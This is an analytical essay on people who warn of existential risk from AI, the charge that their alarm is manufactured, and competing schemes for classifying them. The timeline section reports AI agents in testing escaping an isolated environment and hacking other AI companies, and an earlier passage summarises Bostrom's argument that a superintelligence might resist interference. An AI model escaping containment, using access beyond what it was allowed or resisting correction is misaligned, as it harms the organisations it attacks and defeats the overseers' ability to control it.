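# People who warn of existential risk from AI: how they are classified, who they are, and the charge of manufactured panic

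## The people who warn, and what their critics allege

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it for decades, and since 2023 senators and the heads of the largest AI companies have discussed it too. Here, "advocate" means anyone who publicly warns of this risk, whatever remedy they favour. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for the same people. Some critics dispute the advocates' arguments. Others say that the alarm is a moral panic (sociologists' term for a surge of public fear out of proportion to the threat), or that donors and AI companies manufactured it.

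### The vocabulary

AI safety is the field and community that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which *‘AI could kill all humans’* (The Financial Express) explains as the question of whether a system will keep acting on human intentions and values as it becomes more capable. The term "AI safety" sounds broader than its usual meaning. A small circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised it, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). The neighbouring field of AI ethics deals with harms already under way, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. A person can care about both, but the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out everything else comes largely from the ethics side.

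Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Many of them give away a fixed share of their income, typically a tenth, and the movement's donors fund much AI safety work. The rationalist community grew up around blogs about reasoning well under uncertainty, especially those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote extensively about the danger of machines smarter than people. Longtermists hold that the interests of distant future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. These groups overlap so much that Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, coined one name for all of them, the "REL nexus", and wrote that its members are everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it. Not every advocate came from these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize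 for his part in developing AI, came to fear it after a career in academic computer science and at Google.

The same circles popularised p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. People now ask about it almost as small talk. Shapira, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, an episode of his podcast, asks two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs. The answers are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions and cover different periods. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano as giving even odds of doom "shortly after" AI reaches human level, a figure that assumes AI gets there. Others give a number for the coming decade, or no date at all. Even the figure reported for one person can vary. Alexander puts Hinton's at 10% to 50%, while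 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts it at 10% to 20%. A post at Talking Points Memo makes the harsher complaint that nobody has any framework from which to derive such probabilities. That seems right as a warning against treating them as measurements, though "10%" is still more definite than "it could happen".

### From 2014 to the summer of 2026

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its best-known statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI system smarter than the smartest humans. Bostrom argued that such a system might have reason to gather resources and resist interference whatever its final goal, so its makers could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico for what Alexander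 calls the first big AI safety conference. Elon Musk attended and afterwards agreed to donate $10 million to the cause.

Two public statements brought the subject to a mass audience in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of the major AI companies. Hinton left Google that month so that he could speak freely. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

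The advocates gained an incident to point to in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Members of the House also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would give Congress authority to switch off models that threaten the public.

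### Coxon, Hubinger and the reaction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said his colleagues in the industry sincerely thought that AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt.

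His claims in interviews were narrower than the headlines. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* records, and that he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that it would cut corners as the pressure grew. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" unless he meant that racing at all is irresponsible, as he appears to have done.

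The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and still works there, replied that Coxon was right. His personal estimate of the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade was more than 10%, though like Coxon he rated the risk from present models as low. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

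Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Far more senior people had said much the same and drawn far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post explaining his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's exit from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the spring, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, so Coxon's warning reached an audience already angry with the industry.

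Television and newspapers covered the story at once, and some reporters and critics asked how spontaneous it was. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the student publication The Stanford Review, points out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. It infers a premeditated campaign by effective altruists. The timing shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but not who else took part. Most of the remaining evidence consists of old forum accounts, past employers, shared donors and a marriage.

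Politicians responded nearly as fast as the press. Within 36 hours Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for colleagues. Ted Cruz, a Republican better known for wanting to beat China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, while the government said its AI Security Institute would go on testing the most advanced models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the government and the leading laboratories to limit the pace of development together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours. Many critics found this suspicious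 because the companies racing to build the technology were now the most prominent in warning about it.

### Since October

The warnings have become more urgent. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI development there, judged by test scores, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months, and its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months", as The Business Times reported in *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that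 would kill very large numbers of people. These views are outliers even within AI safety, where Mother Jones puts the consensus at a few years. OpenAI released richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

A leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus contained a warning of "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on models that can build their own successors. Coxon was there, and he says in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) that slowing the companies is now "a political problem" rather than a technical one.

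### Four charges under one name

In a short notice for *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* ("AI: who profits from the fear of the end of the world?"), the French outlet Blast says that this fear draws investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules, and makes people forget the energy consumed and the jobs at risk. The phrase "manufactured panic" commonly combines accusations in this way, and four of them should be considered separately.

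- The alarm is out of proportion to the danger. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of emerging technologies at RAND, says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", since every one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead there.
- Donors built the alarm. David Wojick, in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, says that effective altruists' money pays action groups to sound it, and that a bigger scare then brings in more money.
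- AI companies profit from it. Michael Hiltzik, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist, suggests that the warning in Anthropic's prospectus may be "doom-bragging", a way of advertising how powerful the product is, though he offers this as one of three possible motives.
- It draws attention from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that, whatever the executives sincerely believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid answering for harms already known.

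Only Vermeer's charge is about the danger itself. Wojick and Hiltzik make claims about causes and motives, while Lennard makes one about effects, which could be true even if every advocate were sincere and correct. The donor and company charges conflict more than people who make both tend to notice, since in one the warnings serve wealthy outsiders who want to slow the industry down, and in the other they serve an industry that wants to sell more. Critics have used Amodei's essay to support each charge. The Stanford Review presents it as the culmination of an altruists' campaign, while Lennard sees billionaires changing the subject. Philip Ball, in Prospect, combines several of the charges when he says that the industry has "groomed" the public for years to receive such warnings with awe. He objects to the framing, and says the real counter-argument is not about the probabilities.

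### Where a belief comes from, and whether it is true

Even if Wojick is right in every detail and donors paid for the whole alarm, it would not follow that advanced AI is safe. Philosophers call this inference the genetic fallacy, which is to conclude that a belief is false because its origin is discreditable. People can come to hold true beliefs through money, fashion or luck. The Stanford Review partly concedes this when it allows that the proposals it attacks might well reduce existential risk. Coxon's enormous audience is likewise no reason to believe him over Hinton or Sharma. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

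A speaker's interest does matter when listeners must take the speaker's word. How strongly that word counts as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. In Bayesian terms, the listener multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real, and that a company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. The ratio is 9/8, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. If the speaker instead stood to lose by warning, and would do so 50% of the time if the danger were real but 10% of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 36%. A listener who discounts the company's word entirely should stay at 10%,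 because the company's interest in warning isn't evidence against the danger.

It helps to know what a speaker said before they had a commercial interest in the warning. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Alexander, himself a well-known rationalist writer, reasonably emphasizes this, since a company's need for customers cannot explain a statement made before the company existed.

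Coxon is a harder case. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether that weakened his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and explained that he liked money, in an exchange NDTV reported in *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he pledged the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. The shares could have biased him either way. They gave him a reason to spread alarm if alarm inflates the value of AI companies, but he was arguing against his own financial interest if the slowdown he wants would cut OpenAI's value.

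Coxon's shares are relevant to only part of what he said. They matter when he describes what colleagues fear in private, because readers must then rely on his honesty. Hubinger, Marks and Benton corroborate that account, though all three work for one of the companies he accuses. But anyone can examine his argument that superintelligence could kill everyone without knowing what he owns. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, did roughly this. Talking Points Memo quotes him as finding Coxon too alarmist about timing, but his first-hand account of how two laboratories think "disconcerting (and plausible)".

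Interests deserve the most weight when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as is the case with METR's November findings. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. METR takes no money from the laboratories, but it can study Anthropic only with the company's cooperation, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. The estimate of a doubled pace could still be right, but readers have to rely on the good faith of METR and Anthropic for a number that forecasters have already built into their timelines.

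## Classifications by commentators and scholars, and the criteria they use

Critics who say that donors or companies manufactured the alarm about AI have to specify whose alarm they mean. Commentators and scholars have classified the people who warn of existential risk by at least five criteria: how sure they are of catastrophe, the politics they pursue, which harms they put first, where their ideas come from, and the part they play in spreading the message. Altman warned about superhuman AI before he started OpenAI and now runs one of the companies racing to build it, so his classification depends heavily on which criterion a writer uses.

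### Confidence in catastrophe

People in AI safety often divide experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain on the present course, and many put its probability, or p(doom), above 95%. Most of them reason from a theory that general intelligence has a core ingredient, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, and which a machine either has or doesn't. They think a machine that acquired it could copy itself, think at digital speed and far surpass people almost at once. The methods that control today's systems would then fail, because researchers developed them on systems without the ingredient. Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of this view. Other doomers expect such machines too soon for anyone to learn how to control them.

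Worriers find several routes to catastrophe plausible, such as misuse, a gradual loss of control over the economy, or a machine that seizes power, but they are less confident in any one of them. Their estimates of the risk run from below 0.1% to above 90%. Some want to push ahead with advanced AI because they see no other way to learn how to align it, while others think this is reckless. Dismissers hold that the risk should play no part in policy. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, counts as a Dismisser because he expects control to be easy.

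The scheme's categories don't match people's estimates of the risk, although it is meant to measure confidence. A worrier who puts the risk at 90% and a doomer who puts it at 95% differ mainly in their theory of intelligence. Dismissers are classified by their conclusions about policy, which they can reach from almost any estimate. One may think the danger is real but every proposed remedy is worse, another may think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and a few wouldn't mind if machines replaced us. So a person could put the risk at 5% and be a dismisser, while someone who puts it at 0.1% counts as a worrier.

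Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has proposed terms based only on p(doom). They refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Someone with a p(doom) below 2% is an "AGI risk fractionalist", from 2% to about 20% "AGI-wary", from there to about 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above that "AGI-grim". Two coders given the same number would nearly always agree, but they might be working from different numbers. Hinton is wary if his estimate is 10% to 20%, but could be either wary or alarmed if it is 10% to 50%. Christiano's 50% estimate assumes that AI reaches human level, so his band depends on whether the coder keeps that assumption. Bensinger sensibly has separate terms for opinions on whether and when to build AGI, since people with the same p(doom) can want opposite things.

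### What "doomer" means

In the widest sense, a doomer is anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. This includes everyone who signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 in good faith, including the heads of AI companies. In a narrower sense, a doomer thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues do. In arguments about climate change, a doomer is usually someone who thinks disaster is inevitable and effort is pointless. Hardly anyone thinks this about AI, but readers who know the climate usage may assume the word means the same here. People also use the word for those who fear that AI will ruin artists, those who dislike new technology in general, and occasionally those who think AI will always be weak. Many people who fear extinction from AI are optimistic about almost every other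 technology.

Because "doomer" has so many meanings, a writer can draw a false conclusion from true statements by switching between them. Hinton is a doomer in the sense that he takes extinction seriously, and doomers in another sense believe that humanity is probably finished. A writer who combines the two could conclude that Hinton believes this too, but he puts the chance at only 10% to 20%.

The shift occurs within a single article in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote for Techdirt in the spring of 2023. She sets out to name the people who brought "AI doomerism" into the mainstream, beginning with Altman, and says hers is "not the full list of AI doomers". Later she defines a doomer as someone who meets all of seven criteria. A doomer invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science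 fiction, says that AI must be stopped because of its godlike power, thinks that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and wants frightened people to fund his work. The seventh criterion, supplied by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, is that doomers ignore trade-offs. Altman fails at least one of these, since he is building the technology and not trying to stop it. By Weiss-Blatt's count, Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, meet all seven, while Gary Marcus, who had asked on Twitter whether fearing misinformation made him a doomer, does not.

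A worse problem is that the definition assumes what a critic needs to show. Readers have to examine the argument before they can judge whether a scenario is fake and whether anyone has evidence for it. Two coders who disagreed about the danger would therefore disagree about who is a doomer. The definition also excludes anyone with a shred of evidence, so the remaining doomers are wrong by definition. Weiss-Blatt can argue that Yudkowsky has no evidence, but classifying him as a doomer adds nothing to that argument.

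### Political aims, and which harms come first

*AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. Schneier and Sanders see the debate as a contest over power and resources, and they want readers to look past what people say to what they are after. The doomsayers fear a machine that nobody can control, and include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another scientist the press calls a godfather of AI. The reformers, including Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini, want action on discrimination, badly paid data work and automated weapons. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with this group. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders place Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in this group because the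 rules they were requesting would burden start-ups and protect the largest companies.

Yet Altman had signed the extinction statement five months earlier, and had already described the bad case for AI as "lights out for all of us". To call him a warrior, Schneier and Sanders have to give his presumed motives more weight than his words. They may be right about him, but another researcher could apply their rule only by guessing at executives' motives. The categories also overlap. Schneier and Sanders observe that many of the doomsayers were going "full steam ahead" with development. The head of an AI company who fears extinction, asks for regulation and wants to stay ahead of China would fit two camps.

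The doomsayer category also makes it easy to attribute one member's opinions to another. Soon after naming Hinton and Bengio, the essay brings up Elon Musk's reported wish to restrict the vote to parents, and dismissive remarks about climate change attributed to Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy founder of AI safety organisations. One of the first readers to comment objected that Musk's proposals on other subjects had nothing to do with AI risk. This reader was worried because human-level AI might arrive within ten years, not because of any unusual concern for the distant future. This is a good objection, and the warnings of autumn 2026 strengthen it because they concerned the coming months or years.

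The division between AI safety and AI ethics sorts people by which harms they put first. Outsiders can miss it, despite the bitterness between the two fields. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were more or less synonymous, and said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, thinks they differ mainly in emphasis. He would stop describing ethics as concerned with the near term and safety with the long term, as is common, because many experts now expect the decisive advances within the decade.

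He had expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he reports that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about the ethicists' work, only about being told to stop talking. This finding deserves some credit because it surprised him, though it rests on his reading and conversations rather than a count. One would also expect this asymmetry if the safety side was already getting the attention.

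Classifying people by how they rank harms is practical because most will state their ranking if asked, but it forces a choice that many of them don't make. Hinton told an interviewer that he considers being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and in the same sentence that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". A coder would put him in the safety group based on the harm he ranks first, but could put him in both groups based on what he wants done.

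### Weiss-Blatt's lists of people and organisations

Weiss-Blatt has also classified the advocates by their role in spreading the message. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published in Freethink, she attributes the public discussion of AI risk to the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The leading rationalists she names are Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Bostrom and Scott Alexander, and the main organisations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. For effective altruism, she names the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She argues that journalists who quote a warning should tell readers who is giving it, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

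Her request is reasonable, and her best evidence for the movements' reach comes from a member, Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong. He wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has an obvious reason to overrate his own forum, but some of his claims are easy to check, including that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg posted there early on and that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a rationalist workshop in 2015.

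The people on Habryka's list founded or run the companies that build AI. That is also a problem for Weiss-Blatt's claim in Freethink that AI optimists build while the doomsayers try to stop them "by any means necessary". Either being influenced by LessWrong doesn't make someone a doomsayer, in which case that influence is poor evidence of how far doomerism has spread, or many doomsayers build AI. She also attributes talk of burning down laboratories and shooting developers to the doomers' discourse in general, without saying how many of the people she lists have said such things.

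Her two lists overlap, as she acknowledges. She quotes Alexander's admission that he was conflating the movements to save effort, and a newsletter that describes them as overlapping almost entirely. The overlap matters little for mapping a network. It matters more that a list of roles and a list of beliefs pick out different people. The role lists include donors who seldom speak in public and omit Hinton and Bengio, whose warnings reached far more people than most of the organisations did. These lists would also omit many people who sign open letters. In *Publications*, an online list of her work, Weiss-Blatt maintains that many of the professors who sign are not worried about extinction at all and have lent their credibility to people who are.

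### TESCREAL and the argument from descent

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to a bundle of seven ideologies: Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her, and Torres is a former longtermist. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation published by Truthdig, Torres says they coined the acronym TESCREAL because so many people in their draft belonged to several of these movements that listing them each time had become unmanageable. Torres adds that Bostrom alone had ties to nearly all of them.

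Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement around 1990. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself and soon towers over us, and modern cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres connect these to the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, and all of them to the AI industry. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, and with Torres's own explanations the argument comes to roughly this:

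1. Beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which proposed to go beyond humanity instead of merely perfecting it.
3. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics, and count modern transhumanism as part of it.
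4. The seven ideologies share this ancestry and many of their members. They also share an expectation of either paradise or apocalypse, the discriminatory attitudes of the first eugenicists, and the support of very rich people in technology.
5. These ideologies drive the race to AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped to write the first book on AGI, wanted it in order to create posthuman beings, and billionaires have since put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.
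6. A system for every purpose has no defined purpose against which anyone could test it, so the race yields unsafe products. Talk of existential safety then helps the companies to avoid answering for the harm.

People who warn of extinction enter at the fourth step. Torres describes accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and doomers as two schools within one movement. Both imagine the same future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgment that the visions of the accelerationists and the effective altruists are "more or less identical".

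The steps need different kinds of evidence, and some could be wrong without undermining the rest. Someone who had never heard of Galton could accept the sixth step, because the difficulty of testing a machine meant to do everything is an engineering problem. The claim about discriminatory attitudes is weaker than it looks. Torres says that their first article on the subject was largely a catalogue of the more egregious statements, and that such statements turn up everywhere once one starts looking. Such a catalogue can prove that prominent members said offensive things. To show that the attitudes are pervasive, Gebru and Torres would need to know how common they are, and preferably whether they are more common than among other academics and engineers.

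James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to Gebru and Torres's whole method. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they agree with some of the criticism of the ideologies and of the billionaires. But they argue that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each of the seven ideologies, and that linking the ideologies through shared donors and friends is how conspiracy theorists reason. They made the same case in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes is a transhumanist and has an interest in defending the word, but his examples of left-wing transhumanists still show that transhumanism doesn't dictate a person's politics.

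Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, makes the objection more precise by comparing Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. They share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future, and Brennan credits the acronym with making these visible to outsiders. But Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections and free speech, which a visitor from the Middle Ages would notice first, and the two parties still don't want the same government.

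Brennan adds that accepting one item in the bundle doesn't commit anyone to the others. Some effective altruists fear AI but don't want to become posthuman, and some who accept the argument about AI deny that a universe with more but worse-off people can be better than one with fewer, better-off people. People also don't need to be longtermists to worry about AI. If they think it may cause extinction within thirty years, their own lives and their children's are reason enough, so their disagreement with Torres is mostly about facts. Torres, one of the inventors of the term TESCREAL, also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most contested policy of all.

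*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about apocalyptic religion to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. This genealogy, if correct, helps explain their vocabulary but doesn't show whether they are right. The same is true of the link to eugenicists in the first two steps, because judging a view by its origins is the genetic fallacy.

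Gebru and Torres have a partial reply. Their paper grants, in Jaiswal's summary, that many who work on AGI don't hold these views or realise how close they are to people who do. Its claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, which requires only that the founders and funders held these views. Pointing out that the same people kept turning up in the same places also isn't the same as alleging a plot. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and Gebru says she first suspected a loose connection to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one in Goertzel's writing. This seems a fair defence of TESCREAL as intellectual history. TESCREAL still doesn't work as a way to classify living people, because someone in the bundle might want to build AGI or to ban it.

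### Sorting the sceptics

Advocates also classify their opponents. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) begins with a long list of insults that doubters have aimed at his side, among them "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "quasi-sociopathic". He then distinguishes deniers, who reject concern even about systems already in use, from sceptics, who doubt the danger from a future superintelligence. He grants that scepticism is more reasonable, since no one can yet test a superintelligence. He uses "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe.

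He then explains why people become sceptics. Some have no training in the subject, and some are experts in the wrong part of it, since building AI doesn't qualify a person to judge its safety. Professional sceptics doubt things by habit. Others haven't read the literature, or have met only weak versions of its arguments. Many have careers, funding or stock options that depend on AI development going ahead, and he compares them to tobacco company representatives who told the public that cigarettes were safe.

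Yampolskiy's criticisms resemble Weiss-Blatt's. She accuses doomers of too much science fiction, and he complains that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to comment. Both also accuse their opponents of making a living from their position, doomers from panic and sceptics from its absence. Yampolskiy defines every type of sceptic by a defect, which leaves no place for one who has read the literature, has nothing at stake and still isn't persuaded. His rule about the wrong experts also counts against his ally Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks, one of the specialisms that Yampolskiy says confer no authority on safety. The consensus that deniers supposedly contradict is largely that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried.

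His taxonomy of objections is more useful because it sorts arguments rather than the people who make them. It has six headings, for objections about priorities, technical feasibility, safety work, ethics, bias and everything else. "Superintelligence is impossible" is a technical objection, as is "we can always just turn it off", while "short-term concerns matter more" belongs under priorities. A reader can use this list without deciding whether anyone is ignorant or corrupt. One person may also make several of the objections, which would be a problem if the list sorted people into camps.

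### Six people under five schemes

The table classifies six people under the schemes for advocates. Coxon represents the street campaigners, whom he joined outside Anthropic's offices in November, though he has worked at two leading laboratories and probably few of them have. An asterisk marks a placement that appears in the scheme's original source. The rest are inferences from the person's statements and career. "Unlisted" means that Weiss-Blatt does not name the person among the leading figures in either of the two articles above.

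| Person | Statement or act | Confidence | Political aim | Harms first | Descent | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Ranks smarter machines above bias as a threat, but calls both serious | Worrier | Doomsayer* | Safety | Outside TESCREAL | Unlisted |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023 | Worrier | Doomsayer* | Safety | Outside TESCREAL | Unlisted |
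| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Expects superhuman AI to kill "literally everyone" | Doomer | Doomsayer | Safety | Inside* | Leading figure; lives off panic* |
| Dario Amodei | Urged laboratories and government in 2026 to limit the pace together | Worrier | Doomsayer or warrior | Safety | Unclear | Unlisted |
| Sam Altman | Called the bad case "lights out for all of us" | Worrier | Warrior* | Safety, with disinformation and cyberattacks close behind | Inside* | Markets through panic* |
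| Jacob Coxon | Fears self-improving systems, not current models; calls slowing the companies "a political problem" | Worrier, though he gives no figure | Doomsayer | Safety | Disputed | Unlisted; his resignation came later |

Altman's grouping changes the most depending on the criterion. He is grouped with Hinton by confidence but opposed to him by political aim, and he is grouped by intellectual descent with Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down what Altman is building. Hinton and Yudkowsky are both classed as doomsayers and placed in the safety category, but their confidence differs greatly and only Yudkowsky comes from the rationalist world. A charge that holds for one of them may therefore not apply to the other. For example, if donors paid for Yudkowsky's whole career, that would not explain why Hinton left Google.

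The donor and company charges are often about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Critics who follow donors pick advocates by descent or role and focus on Yudkowsky and the nonprofits, while critics who follow the companies' revenue focus on Altman and Amodei. Both can be right about the people they describe, but it is a mistake to label everyone a "doomer" and apply both charges to all of them.

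### Overlap, agreement between coders, and consent

Only Bensinger's bands are mutually exclusive. The TESCREAL ideologies overlap by design, and the only firm boundary is between people inside the bundle and people outside it. That boundary is hard to apply to Amodei. Gebru points out that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, and Habryka says that a substantial part of its leadership reads or writes on LessWrong. One coder might include Amodei on this evidence, while another might require him to profess one of the seven beliefs. Coxon's disputed ties to effective altruism raise the same difficulty.

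The coders would agree most easily about which harms each person puts first, but in this table that is because all six people give nearly the same answer. The column would distinguish people better if the table included Gebru or Buolamwini. Schneier and Sanders's scheme separates Altman from Hinton, as any useful scheme probably should, but it requires coders to guess at motives. A researcher could make it more reliable by coding the policy each person supports instead of their motives. This would put Torres and Yudkowsky in the same group, though both would object.

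Most of those classified would accept "AI safety" or "AI ethics", and many people call themselves rationalists or effective altruists. Few accept "doomer", and Yampolskiy concedes that many of the people he labels deniers call themselves sceptics. At least one person has applied the TESCREAL label to himself. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres notes that Andreessen for a time described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it, and he is one of the loudest opponents of people who warn of existential risk from AI.

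A label can be accurate even if the person it describes rejects it, since few panic-mongers would call themselves that. But such rejections limit what researchers can count. They can survey people about their p(doom), the policies they support and whether they consider themselves effective altruists, but can't usefully ask them whether they invent fake scenarios or whether their ideas descend from Galton's.

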